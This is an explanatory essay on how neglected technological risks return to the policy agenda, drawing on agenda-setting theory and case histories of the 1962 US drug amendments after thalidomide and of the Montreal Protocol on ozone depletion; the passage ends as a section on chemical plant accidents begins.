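# How sidelined technological risks have returned to the policy agenda

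## How a risk enters, leaves and re-enters the policy agenda

The policy agenda is the set of problems that officials are giving serious attention to at a given time. Modern technologies create more risks than any government can attend to at once, so most never reach the agenda, and some drop off before anyone has dealt with them. A sidelined risk is one that officials once considered, or were credibly warned about, and then stopped acting on. Sidelined risks sometimes return. Damage to the ozone layer, accidents at chemical plants, untested chemicals in consumer goods, financial derivatives and research on dangerous pathogens went through periods of neglect before governments took them up again, and artificial intelligence (AI) may be on a similar course.

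Since about 1960, political scientists have studied how issues gain and lose official attention, mainly in the United States and in fields such as health, transport, the environment and natural disasters. None of their theories covers a risk's whole movement onto the agenda, off it and back on. Some explain why attention fades and others why it revives, and they fit together reasonably well.

### Defining and counting attention

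John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy* (1984), which shaped most later work on agenda-setting, drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government who dealt with health and transport. Kingdon distinguished the governmental agenda, the subjects that get serious attention, from the decision agenda, the shorter list of subjects on which officials are about to decide. A risk can stay on the governmental agenda for years without ever reaching the decision agenda.

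Researchers can't observe attention directly, so they count traces of it, such as committee hearings, bills, speeches in a legislature and news stories. To see how disease outbreaks moved attention, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, counted New York Times stories that named COVID-19, SARS, Ebola, avian flu or swine flu in the headline or opening paragraph, quarter by quarter from 1995 to 2020. They ran the same search on the Congressional Record, the transcript of what members of Congress say on the floor. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) instead counts the 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished one of its organisations. Peters and Hogwood reasoned that someone has to decide to set up an agency, whereas a budget can grow by itself as more people qualify for a benefit.

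Each of these counts is an imperfect measure. A sponsor can introduce a bill with little effort, a committee can hold a hearing to bury a proposal, and a government can rearrange its agencies without changing their work. Still, studies have found that a rise in government attention makes serious policy change more likely. Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones (2006) cite this evidence in *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas* to reject an earlier suspicion among political scientists that leaders made a show of attending to issues on which they meant to do nothing.

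### How a risk drops off

The best-known account of fading attention is *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), in which the economist Anthony Downs divided the life of a domestic issue into five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle. In the pre-problem stage, the harm exists and may alarm specialists, but the public takes little notice. In the second stage, the public discovers the problem with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it quickly. In the third, people realise what a solution would cost. Interest declines gradually in the fourth. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets only occasional notice, although whatever government set up in the meantime may continue.

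Downs based his argument on his own observation, not on measurement. Peters and Hogwood, who set out to test it, also found that he did not make clear whether the government responds before or after people realise what a solution would cost. The order matters for a sidelined risk. If the public loses heart before a law passes, nothing remains once interest fades, but if it loses heart afterwards, a programme already exists, with staff and beneficiaries who will defend it.

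Their own counts did show a cycle. In nearly every policy field, organisational change peaked in at least one decade, and the timing differed between fields. Natural resources had two peaks, with 26 percent of the field's changes in the 1930s and 29 percent in the 1970s, compared with 8 percent in the 1950s. The subject therefore left the agenda and returned within about four decades.

A risk can also stay out of sight because a small circle of institutions handles it. In the punctuated equilibrium theory of the American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, a legislature cannot consider everything, so it hands most subjects to policy subsystems. Each subsystem is a group of officials, legislators, firms and experts who deal with one field, usually in agreement and away from public scrutiny. Policy inside it changes in small steps. Large changes come when the subject moves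 beyond the subsystem, either because leading politicians start to discuss it or because critics find another venue, such as a court, a state government or a rival committee, that has authority over it and is willing to hear them.

Civilian nuclear power in the United States followed this pattern. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) recall that Americans in 1955 expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter", and that two decades later they were just as sure it was dangerous. In an article the same year, Baumgartner and Jones used the phrase "subsystem collapse" for what happens when people who do not support the industry gain a real say in decisions about it.

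Budgets offer a way to test the theory. If governments adjusted steadily to new information, the yearly percentage changes in spending on each subject would form a bell curve. Jones, Baumgartner and James True found that in the United States most changes are tiny and very large ones are much more common than they would be in a bell curve. Baumgartner and colleagues report a similar pattern elsewhere, including in France since 1815, where it changed little under quite different constitutions. That suggests the long quiet periods and sudden jumps come at least partly from the limits of human attention, not just from American institutions. The pattern does not help predict which subject will jump next.

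Some neglect is deliberate. E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that the outcome of a political dispute depends on how many people join it, so the winning side has reason to keep others out. Two years later, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described a second "face" of power, the ability to prevent a question from coming up for decision. Thomas Birkland found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) that groups with something to lose from an accident try to keep discussion of it narrow, while their opponents try to widen it. DeLeo and colleagues describe two further tactics: presenting a preventable harm as unforeseeable, which shifts the blame from people to chance, and flooding the debate with a favoured account of the problem to crowd out others.

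### How a risk comes back

Kingdon's explanation of why an issue returns draws on the "garbage can" model of organisational choice, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces to a 1972 article. In that model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon simplified this into three streams. The problem stream holds conditions that people have come to see as problems because of statistics, the results of existing programmes or a striking event. The policy stream holds proposals, which specialists in agencies, universities, legislative offices and interest groups refine for years. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from organised interests and who holds office.

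A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide. Because it is short, proposals that already exist have a large advantage. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, describes the preparatory work, which Kingdon called "softening up": specialists refine an idea until it looks technically feasible, affordable and compatible with the values of the people who must approve it. When a window opens, someone has to connect the proposal to the problem, and a person or group that invests time and reputation in doing so is called a policy entrepreneur. The entrepreneur often has the proposal first and then looks for a problem to attach it to.

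Schiff applied this scheme to 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. The documents often mentioned ethics, but the overwhelming majority of the events and statistics they cited concerned economic benefits and competition between countries, and general statements about ethics seldom led to specific proposals. Schiff tentatively explains this through the policy stream, suggesting that privacy seems to have technical remedies that officials could propose, while a serious effort to reduce inequality might conflict with the aim of faster innovation.

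Sudden disasters have been studied more than anything else that opens policy windows. Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience, which Birkland (2018) argues was too broad. Birkland's own definition, from *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, has five conditions.

- The event is sudden. Harm that builds up slowly gives the public no moment of discovery, and gives the responsible firm or agency time to prepare an answer.
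- It is relatively rare. Road accidents kill far more people than air crashes do, and each one makes far less news.
- It does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm to come. A near miss, in which serious harm was possible but did not happen, can therefore count.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest, so that there are identifiable victims who can organise.
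- Officials and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Officials who know first can settle on an account of what happened before anyone asks them for one.

Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events, since nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 failed several of the definition's conditions, because experts had expected a pandemic, it spread over months and it was not confined to any one place. Yet it plainly dominated the agenda. They also point out that the 2009 swine flu and the 2014 Ebola epidemic grew fast enough to affect governments much as a sudden disaster would. The definition is best read as describing events that tend to command attention by themselves, without ruling out other routes onto the agenda. A single event is also usually not enough to open a policy window. DeLeo and colleagues cite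 research on floods in which windows opened after communities had accumulated experience of the problem, sometimes from floods in neighbouring communities.

An entrepreneur rarely succeeds without a coalition, meaning the officials, experts, firms and campaigners who push together for a policy, whatever their separate motives. Paul Sabatier, who developed the advocacy coalition framework in the late 1980s and worked on it for years with Hank Jenkins-Smith, used the word more strictly, for people who share basic beliefs about a problem and coordinate their efforts over a decade or more. In his account, members revise their views on the details of a rule when the evidence changes, but they hardly ever give up their convictions about how serious the problem is or whether government should act on it. Rival coalitions can therefore argue for years without either converting the other, and a major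 change usually needs a shock, such as a disaster, a recession or a shift in public opinion, that alters their relative strength.

Sabatier's framework explains stubborn opposition better than it explains alliances of convenience, which matter a good deal in policy on technological risks. A manufacturer may support a safety rule because its competitors would find it harder to meet, and a campaigner may support the same rule to save lives. The members of such a coalition have to agree on the text of the rule but not on the reasons for it. The coalition tends to fail when they agree on the problem but want different remedies, or when a few well-organised opponents would bear the costs and the benefits would be spread thinly over everyone else.

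### Attention, a new measure and a measure that lasts

An issue can succeed on the policy agenda in several ways, which accounts of disasters often conflate. It may gain attention but nothing else. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings in the United States dominate the news and occupy Congress but seldom change the law, because the parties to the dispute have long held opposing explanations of the problem.

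Attention may also produce a new measure. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But a law passed after a disaster does not in itself show that anyone has learned from the disaster. DeLeo and colleagues observe that many such policies just increase funding for existing programmes, with no assessment of whether those programmes work.

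The evidence is thinner on durability, meaning how far a measure survives after public attention moves on. Peters and Hogwood found that agencies created during a surge of interest were usually replaced by successors with similar tasks, and that outright abolition was less common. For policy areas that peaked in the middle of their period, organisational activity was on average 66 percent greater after the peak decade than before it. The comparison is rough, because for areas that peaked in the 1940s the "before" period covers only 1933 to 1939. It also shows only that government remained active in the field, and an active agency may be dismantling protections rather than adding to them. Even so, the result counts against reading Downs to mean that an issue ends up back where it started.

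### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug amendments

American drug law illustrates most of these mechanisms. In 1937 a company sold the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Stalled reform bills then moved through Congress, and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. If the agency raised no objection within sixty days, the company could go ahead. The Act also let the FDA make rules for drugs still under investigation, but according to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, the agency did not use that authority to regulate clinical trials until 1961, which makes experimental drugs a fairly clear example of a sidelined risk.

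The subject returned to the agenda through a dispute over drug prices. In 1959 Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee who chaired a subcommittee on monopoly, opened hearings on the drug industry after his staff found very large mark-ups. The companies defended their profits by citing the cost of research, which drew questions about the quality of that research. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, later said the industry had "stepped right into the bear trap". He recalled that the evidence companies sent the FDA in those days was often a letter from a doctor who had tried free samples on a few patients and reported that they had all got along fine. At the hearings, a former medical director of the drug company Squibb agreed that many products failed in development, but said the trouble was that companies sold so many of the failures.

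Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961. FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with the agency's historian John Swann, lists its opponents as the industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and members of Kefauver's own party. The White House did not support the bill either, and in 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee weakened it. In Kingdon's terms, Kefauver had a documented problem and a proposal, but the politics were against him.

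Meanwhile the FDA had been holding up thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe that some women took for morning sickness. The Merrell company of Cincinnati applied to sell it in September 1960. The file went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had joined the agency about a month earlier. She found the evidence closer to testimonials than to clinical data and returned the application as incomplete within the sixty-day limit. Early in 1961 she learned from a British journal that the drug could damage nerves, and she asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy. The company complained to her superiors, who backed her. Late that year a paediatrician in Germany and an obstetrician in Australia independently connected the drug with babies born with stunted or missing limbs. Thalidomide caused some 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide.

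The thalidomide case is hard to explain with any theory in which harm alone puts a risk back on the agenda. The German findings were public by the end of 1961, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had seen the affected children in Europe, told the FDA in April and later told Congress. A few press reports appeared, but the matter then got little attention until July, when Kefauver and his staff told the Washington Post about Kelsey's part in it. On 15 July, as Capital & Main recounts, the paper ran Morton Mintz's article about the FDA "heroine" on its front page, and newspapers across the country took up the story. On 3 August President Kennedy sent the committee's chairman amendments that he called "essential to strengthen" the bill (*Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 1962). Both houses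 passed the revised bill unanimously, and he signed it on 10 October.

The focusing event was therefore a newspaper story about a near miss, supplied by a policy entrepreneur with a stalled bill. It fits most of Birkland's conditions. The news was sudden, the threatened group was easy to picture, and most politicians read about it when their voters did, although the FDA and some people in Congress had known for months. The miss was incomplete because Merrell had given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors for a so-called investigation, and they had passed it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, over 600 of them pregnant. Swann estimates that the drug affected about 17 American babies, about 10 of them born to mothers who got it through that scheme.

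TIME's *Medicine* (1962) credited the law to national shock and gave Kefauver's three-year inquiry little recognition. The shock does explain the timing, but without the inquiry there would have been no bill for Kennedy to amend in the first week of August.

From 1962 a company had to show "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, on top of the existing proof of safety. This main new requirement had little to do with what had frightened people, because thalidomide did work as a sedative and the 1938 Act already covered its harmful effects. Econlib, an economics website, criticises the law on these grounds, arguing that the existing safety rules had allowed the FDA to catch the drug early. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, notes that the FDA had never rejected thalidomide and might well have approved it in the end. It also quotes two drug researchers who believed that even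 the 1962 rules would not have kept the drug out. If they are right, Americans escaped because one sceptical reviewer delayed approval, and neither version of the statute guaranteed that outcome.

Several of the law's lesser provisions did address the harm, by closing the gap through which thalidomide had entered the country. This weakens the criticism that the law was wholly beside the point. Junod describes two of these provisions. One made investigators supervise their trials personally and barred them from passing the drug on to other doctors. The other, sponsored by Senator Jacob Javits, required the consent of people taking an experimental drug. Many of the American women who took thalidomide had not known it was experimental. The law also ended the sixty-day default, so a drug could no longer reach the market because an official had missed a deadline.

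Kefauver's original aim of lowering drug prices fared worst. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, Congress took out most of the provisions meant to increase price competition, and TIME expected the law to raise some prices by a few cents. The coalition of 1962 could agree on safe and effective drugs but had never agreed on cheap ones, and thalidomide gave nobody a reason to change their mind.

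The efficacy rule lasted, and it required the FDA to review every drug it had cleared on safety alone since 1938. In 1966 the agency hired the National Research Council, which convened thirty expert panels to evaluate the drugs. Courts blocked the FDA's first attempts to remove drugs from sale. The agency then issued regulations defining an adequate trial, and the courts upheld them. By 1984, more than two decades after the front-page story, the FDA had finished 98 percent of the review and had found that about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective.

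## Ozone depletion, 1974 to 1987

In September 1987, 24 countries agreed to halve their consumption of the chemicals that scientists suspected of thinning the ozone layer. Nobody could identify anyone harmed by the thinning, whereas thalidomide had harmed thousands of children by the time Congress tightened drug law in 1962. The first warning about the ozone layer had come in 1974. The United States acted on it quickly, lost interest around 1980 and returned to it in the mid-1980s.

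### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, which begins roughly ten to fifteen kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator of the 1987 treaty, told a Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that ozone makes up well under one part per million of the atmosphere.

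Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists introduced them as refrigerants around 1930, and because they are cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, manufacturers also used them in spray cans, air conditioners, plastic foam and the cleaning of electronic parts. They are also very stable, which became a problem. Unlike most gases, they do not break down in the lower atmosphere or wash out in the rain. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured traces of CFCs in the air and calculated that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there.

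By 1974 two American scientists had proposed that chlorine could destroy ozone in a chain reaction, but hardly any chlorine seemed to reach the stratosphere. That year Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would carry it there.

1. Over some years a CFC molecule drifts up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom (Cl).
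2. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a loose oxygen atom, and the chlorine comes free again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction ties it up. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years and could build up to 10 to 30 times their concentration at the time. If they were right, the damage would continue for decades after CFC production ended. Measurements could not show whether they were right, because ozone varies naturally from day to day, with the seasons and over the solar cycle, and the expected loss was too small and too slow to stand out.

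### The first round and the quiet years

American companies and consumers acted before federal regulators did. Spray cans were then the largest use of CFCs and the easiest to give up. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other firms followed. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the chemical company DuPont, describes bills in a dozen states, a ban on CFC aerosols in Oregon and compulsory labels in New York. DuPont made about half of America's CFCs and a quarter of the world's. It asked for two or three years' delay while scientists tested the theory, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

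In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act so that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate, without first proving harm, any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health or welfare. A federal ban on most aerosol uses followed in 1978. Smith (1998) estimates that American consumption of CFCs fell by half and that DuPont lost a third of its CFC business. Britain and France did not adopt a similar ban, so their producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols. American producers were left with idle factories and, for more than a decade, could not raise their prices in real terms.

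In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend its controls on CFCs to refrigeration, foam and other uses, and later to ban the chemicals. A National Academy of Sciences report had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16 percent of the ozone layer. CFCs were harder to replace in these uses than in spray cans, where a pump could be used instead. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users that grew to about 500 companies. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that the lobby was needed, since public interest had already faded once CFCs disappeared from American spray cans. The Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981 and disliked new regulation, did not pursue the proposal.

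The scientific case weakened at the same time. As chemists refined their models, the academy's reports of 1982 and 1983 put the likely loss at only 2 to 4 percent. World production also stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983. Officials had respectable reasons to wait, which makes their neglect more forgivable than most, but it also halted the search for substitutes. Edward Parson, a law professor who wrote a history of ozone policy, recalls in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) that DuPont and every other producer ended their research within a year once the threat of regulation receded.

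Up to this point, events followed Downs's issue-attention cycle of alarm, a partial remedy and then boredom. But the alarm had led to the 1977 amendment, which was still law, and to the EPA's 1980 proposal, which the agency had never withdrawn.

### The return, 1984 to 1987

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, sued the EPA in 1984. It argued that the agency's 1980 proposal amounted to a finding that CFCs were dangerous, which obliged the agency to regulate them under the Clean Air Act. The EPA settled by agreeing to decide during 1987 whether more controls were necessary, and it published a plan based on the settlement in January 1986. American producers now had a date by which they might face strict rules that would not apply to their European competitors.

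Separately, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had opened talks on an ozone treaty in 1982. The United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and a few others, known as the Toronto group, wanted other countries to ban CFC aerosols as well, which would have required nothing new of the United States. The European Community, whose firms had plenty of spare capacity, preferred to cap production capacity. Neither side gave way, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments only to research, monitoring and cooperation. But they also asked UNEP to hold technical workshops and reopen talks on binding controls, aiming to finish within two years.

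Scientists had meanwhile begun to pool their assessments. Until then, each country had relied on its own experts, whose conclusions other governments could easily dismiss. From 1984, about 150 scientists from several countries worked on a single report under American leadership. Its sponsors included UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the European Commission. Robert Watson, a British chemist at NASA, chaired the assessment, and its three volumes came out in 1986, in time for the negotiations.

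In May 1985, two months after Vienna, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station at Halley Bay was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted this, and the cause took two more years to establish. In the polar winter, strong winds seal off the air over Antarctica, and it becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the surface of the cloud particles turn chlorine from harmless compounds into reactive ones, which destroy ozone when sunlight returns in spring. The models of the time dealt with reactions between gases and left out the clouds. Benedick notes that chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level without any visible effect before ozone collapsed.

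At first few people noticed the paper. *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* (Grevsmühl and Briday, 2023) traces the attention it later received to NASA, whose scientists confirmed the British result and turned some 140,000 daily satellite readings into maps with a few vivid colours. The maps showed a hole the size of a continent, while the paper had graphed readings from one research station. In October 1985 the US embassy in London invited Farman to meet Watson and see the maps, and Farman recalled that events sped up after that.

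The ozone hole was an unusual focusing event. It met some of Birkland's conditions, since the discovery was sudden, nothing like it had happened before, and it suggested greater harm to come. But the depletion had been growing since about 1979, and the area below it had no residents who could organise. The pictures and the word "hole" drew some of the attention that victims draw after an accident.

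In 1986 David Doniger, a campaigner at the Natural Resources Defense Council, warned that without immediate cuts in CFC emissions the world would face an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump". By then, officials at the Environmental Protection Agency were arguing that only an 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere.

Joseph Steed, an environmental manager at DuPont, and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist there, reviewed the evidence in June 1986. CFC output was rising again because growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the decline in aerosols. In almost every scenario they tested, continued growth led to significant ozone loss. In September the Alliance accepted international limits, and DuPont followed with its own announcement. The company said it still saw no immediate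 danger in current emissions, but because scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth, it thought it "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" and supported a protocol under the Vienna Convention. It had in mind a cap, and no one at the company had offered to halve production. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, Steed and the Alliance's director also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted first, and that a treaty would at least bind the Europeans too.

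Formal talks began in December 1986, and the US delegation called for the near-total elimination of CFCs. The European Community was the main opponent. Benedick recalls finding an official Community instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, the French producer. For a few months in 1987 the harder fight was in Washington, where opponents of regulation within the administration tried to reverse the American position and have Benedick dismissed. Congress, scientists and the press ridiculed their argument that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, and President Reagan personally decided in favour of strong controls. Benedick says American industry stayed conspicuously out of the campaign against regulation, but Parson describes producers complaining loudly throughout the negotiations that they had agreed to a freeze at most and were now being punished for cooperating.

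### What the Montreal Protocol required

The countries that signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 accepted modest cuts, but they also agreed on rules that made staying out costly and deeper cuts fairly easy to adopt.

- **Cuts.** The Protocol covered eight chemicals: five CFCs, and three halons, which are related bromine compounds found in fire extinguishers. Industrial countries were to freeze CFC consumption at its 1986 level from 1989, cut it by 20 percent from 1993 and by 50 percent from 1998. Halons faced only a freeze.
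- **Trade.** Members had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later also products that contained them. A government could not stay out and profit by selling to the countries that had joined.
- **Developing countries.** Those with low consumption per person could delay the cuts by ten years.
- **Revision.** Expert panels were to review the science, technology and economics at least every four years. Members could then tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a qualified majority, and the new limits would bind every member without another round of ratification. Adding a chemical to the list needed a formal amendment.

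An American trade official was the chief US negotiator for the article on cuts and also handled the articles on trade and developing countries. His office had no budget for environmental negotiations, so the State Department paid his expenses. He recorded an oral history with ADST, an association that collects diplomats' memories.

### The ozone hole's part in the treaty

Before Farman's paper on the ozone hole appeared, the NRDC had already sued, the joint scientific assessment was under way and governments had set their two-year target. These dates do not fit very well with the usual account, given in IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, that the discovery of the hole spurred governments to add the controls that Vienna had lacked.

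The negotiators also said they left the Antarctic ozone hole out of the negotiations. Benedick testified that most scientists regarded it as an anomaly that did not match the models and might have had natural causes. The American delegation insisted on arguing from predictions of average global ozone loss, since a contradictory result from Antarctica could otherwise have wrecked the talks. Parson, quoted by Grevsmühl and Briday, found all the records consistent with this account. A large expedition was measuring the Antarctic stratosphere while the delegates finished their work in Montreal, but its scientists did not announce their first results until two weeks after the signing.

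Benedick's version suits his larger argument that governments acted on foresight alone, but Grevsmühl and Briday make a good case that it is incomplete. The maps were in newspapers and on television from late 1985. Scientists showed them at Senate hearings and in talks to diplomats, and the 1986 assessment reproduced several in colour. Watson later told an interviewer that they had impressed the negotiators, especially the Europeans. This is partly the recollection of a man who had shown the maps himself, and it is better evidence that delegates saw them than that they changed anyone's vote. Still, delegates who had seen the maps probably could not put them entirely out of mind.

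The hole therefore cannot explain why talks were taking place, and DuPont's 1986 statement, which relied on rising production, did not mention it. But it may well partly explain why governments that could not agree on an aerosol ban in early 1985 accepted a 50 percent cut in 1987. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole a political trigger, even if it was not a scientific one. That seems about right, although the EPA's deadline and the renewed growth in CFC output also pushed governments toward stricter controls, and nobody can separate their effects.

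### What DuPont had in hand

A second popular account is that substitutes for CFCs made agreement possible. According to The Option Space, a newsletter that uses the case in its list of conditions for international agreement, DuPont dropped its opposition after securing profitable alternatives. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. set out the evidence for this view in a reply to Parson, reproduced in *Lost in Ozone Again* (2011), a post on the blog In It for the Gold. DuPont identified HFC-134a, later the leading substitute for refrigeration, in 1976, and patented a way of making it in 1980. It applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty, and in 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of "a billion-pound market out there". The post also includes an email from an anonymous former lobbyist for the car-parts trade, who remembered that his industry knew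 of substitutes and had an estimate of their cost before the Senate voted on the treaty.

Parson argues that identifying possible substitutes for CFCs was a long way from having working products. Any competent chemist could have listed the candidates in 1974. In 1979 DuPont reported that each had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and would need ten years of research, and most people took this to mean that substitutes were hardly feasible. DuPont had done no further work by 1986, when the EPA asked it to speak at a workshop, so it repeated its message. This time listeners took it to mean that some of the chemicals could work, given several years' effort and a higher price. The breakthroughs came from early 1988 onwards. Parson traces the story of a secret DuPont discovery to interviews with executives at its British rival ICI, who had an obvious interest in portraying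 the American position as a commercial plot.

Records from the company's side mostly support him. By Smith's account, DuPont spent nothing on substitutes in the early 1980s and returned to a normal level of research only in 1988, after the signing. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) dates the revival to 1986 and reports spending of over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. (For the 1970s, Smith gives $3 million to $4 million a year, while Falkner gives some $70 million over five years.) In March 1988 Steed was still telling reporters that HFC-134a looked good but that there "aren't any guarantees", and the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that the remaining safety tests would take five years or more. Pielke's market quotation also dates from 1988, and the Senate voted six months after the signing, so neither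 is good evidence of what substitutes anyone had in 1987.

Maxwell and Briscoe show, however, that DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, in a market that few rivals had the skill or capital to enter. CFCs were by then a poor business, partly because of the aerosol ban. But no customer would pay the higher price while the old chemicals remained on sale, so the profit depended on regulation. Parson's and Pielke's accounts are therefore closer than they seem, since DuPont had a plausible route to a profitable product but needed governments to create the market. Some uses did not require new chemicals. American firms had shown a decade earlier that sprays did not need CFCs, and European firms could now copy them.

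### Tightening since 1987

Within months, the Protocol's members learned that its first cuts were too weak. The Antarctic expedition linked chlorine to the hole. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent over the populated northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 percent in winter, which the models had not predicted. The Greenpeace campaign paper *Du Pont* quotes a letter of 4 March in which DuPont's chairman told senators that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Within three weeks of the letter, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

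In London in 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. President George H. W. Bush later moved the American date forward to the end of 1995, after DuPont executives had urged the EPA to speed up. DuPont had built factories for substitutes and stood to gain from a faster phase-out. Falkner argues that industry's technical choices largely set the pace of these revisions, because governments never seriously considered developing alternatives themselves.

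DuPont did not get everything it had hoped for. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes to need no cleaning, which took away DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC customers. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted HCFCs, less harmful substitutes that still contain chlorine. The list of controlled chemicals has grown from eight to more than 90. The 2016 Kigali Amendment added HFCs, which do not deplete the ozone layer but trap heat, and WMO expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

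Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, which has ended 99 percent of global production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). In the last full assessment, in 2022, scientists concluded that under current policies ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates and adds that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

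A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, peaking at 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026), the US agency that measures the hole with NASA, attributed the 2026 hole's size to the weather and said recovery was still on track.

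Scientists worry more about a loophole from 1987. The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up to make other products, because its drafters assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that these emissions are slowing the repair. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that the leaks and debris from spacecraft could together delay full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s. Detecting these leaks depends on measurements that governments have to keep paying for, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from WMO that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing.

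## Chemical plant accidents, from Bhopal to West, Texas

On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous liquid used to make pesticides, escaped as gas from a tank at a factory in Bhopal, India. The gas reached more than half a million people. The official count of immediate deaths was 2,259. Other counts start at 3,787, and some claims exceed 16,000. The factory belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company that also made methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia.

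Unlike the ozone treaty, US chemical safety law followed a disaster with identifiable victims. Bhopal had thousands, but they lived on another continent, and a much smaller leak at Institute, West Virginia, eight months later did much to convince Americans that they were at risk too. Congress responded with statutes that are still in force. After a fertiliser depot exploded in West, Texas, in 2013, the federal response was an agency rule, which successive administrations have kept rewriting.

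### What the law required before Bhopal

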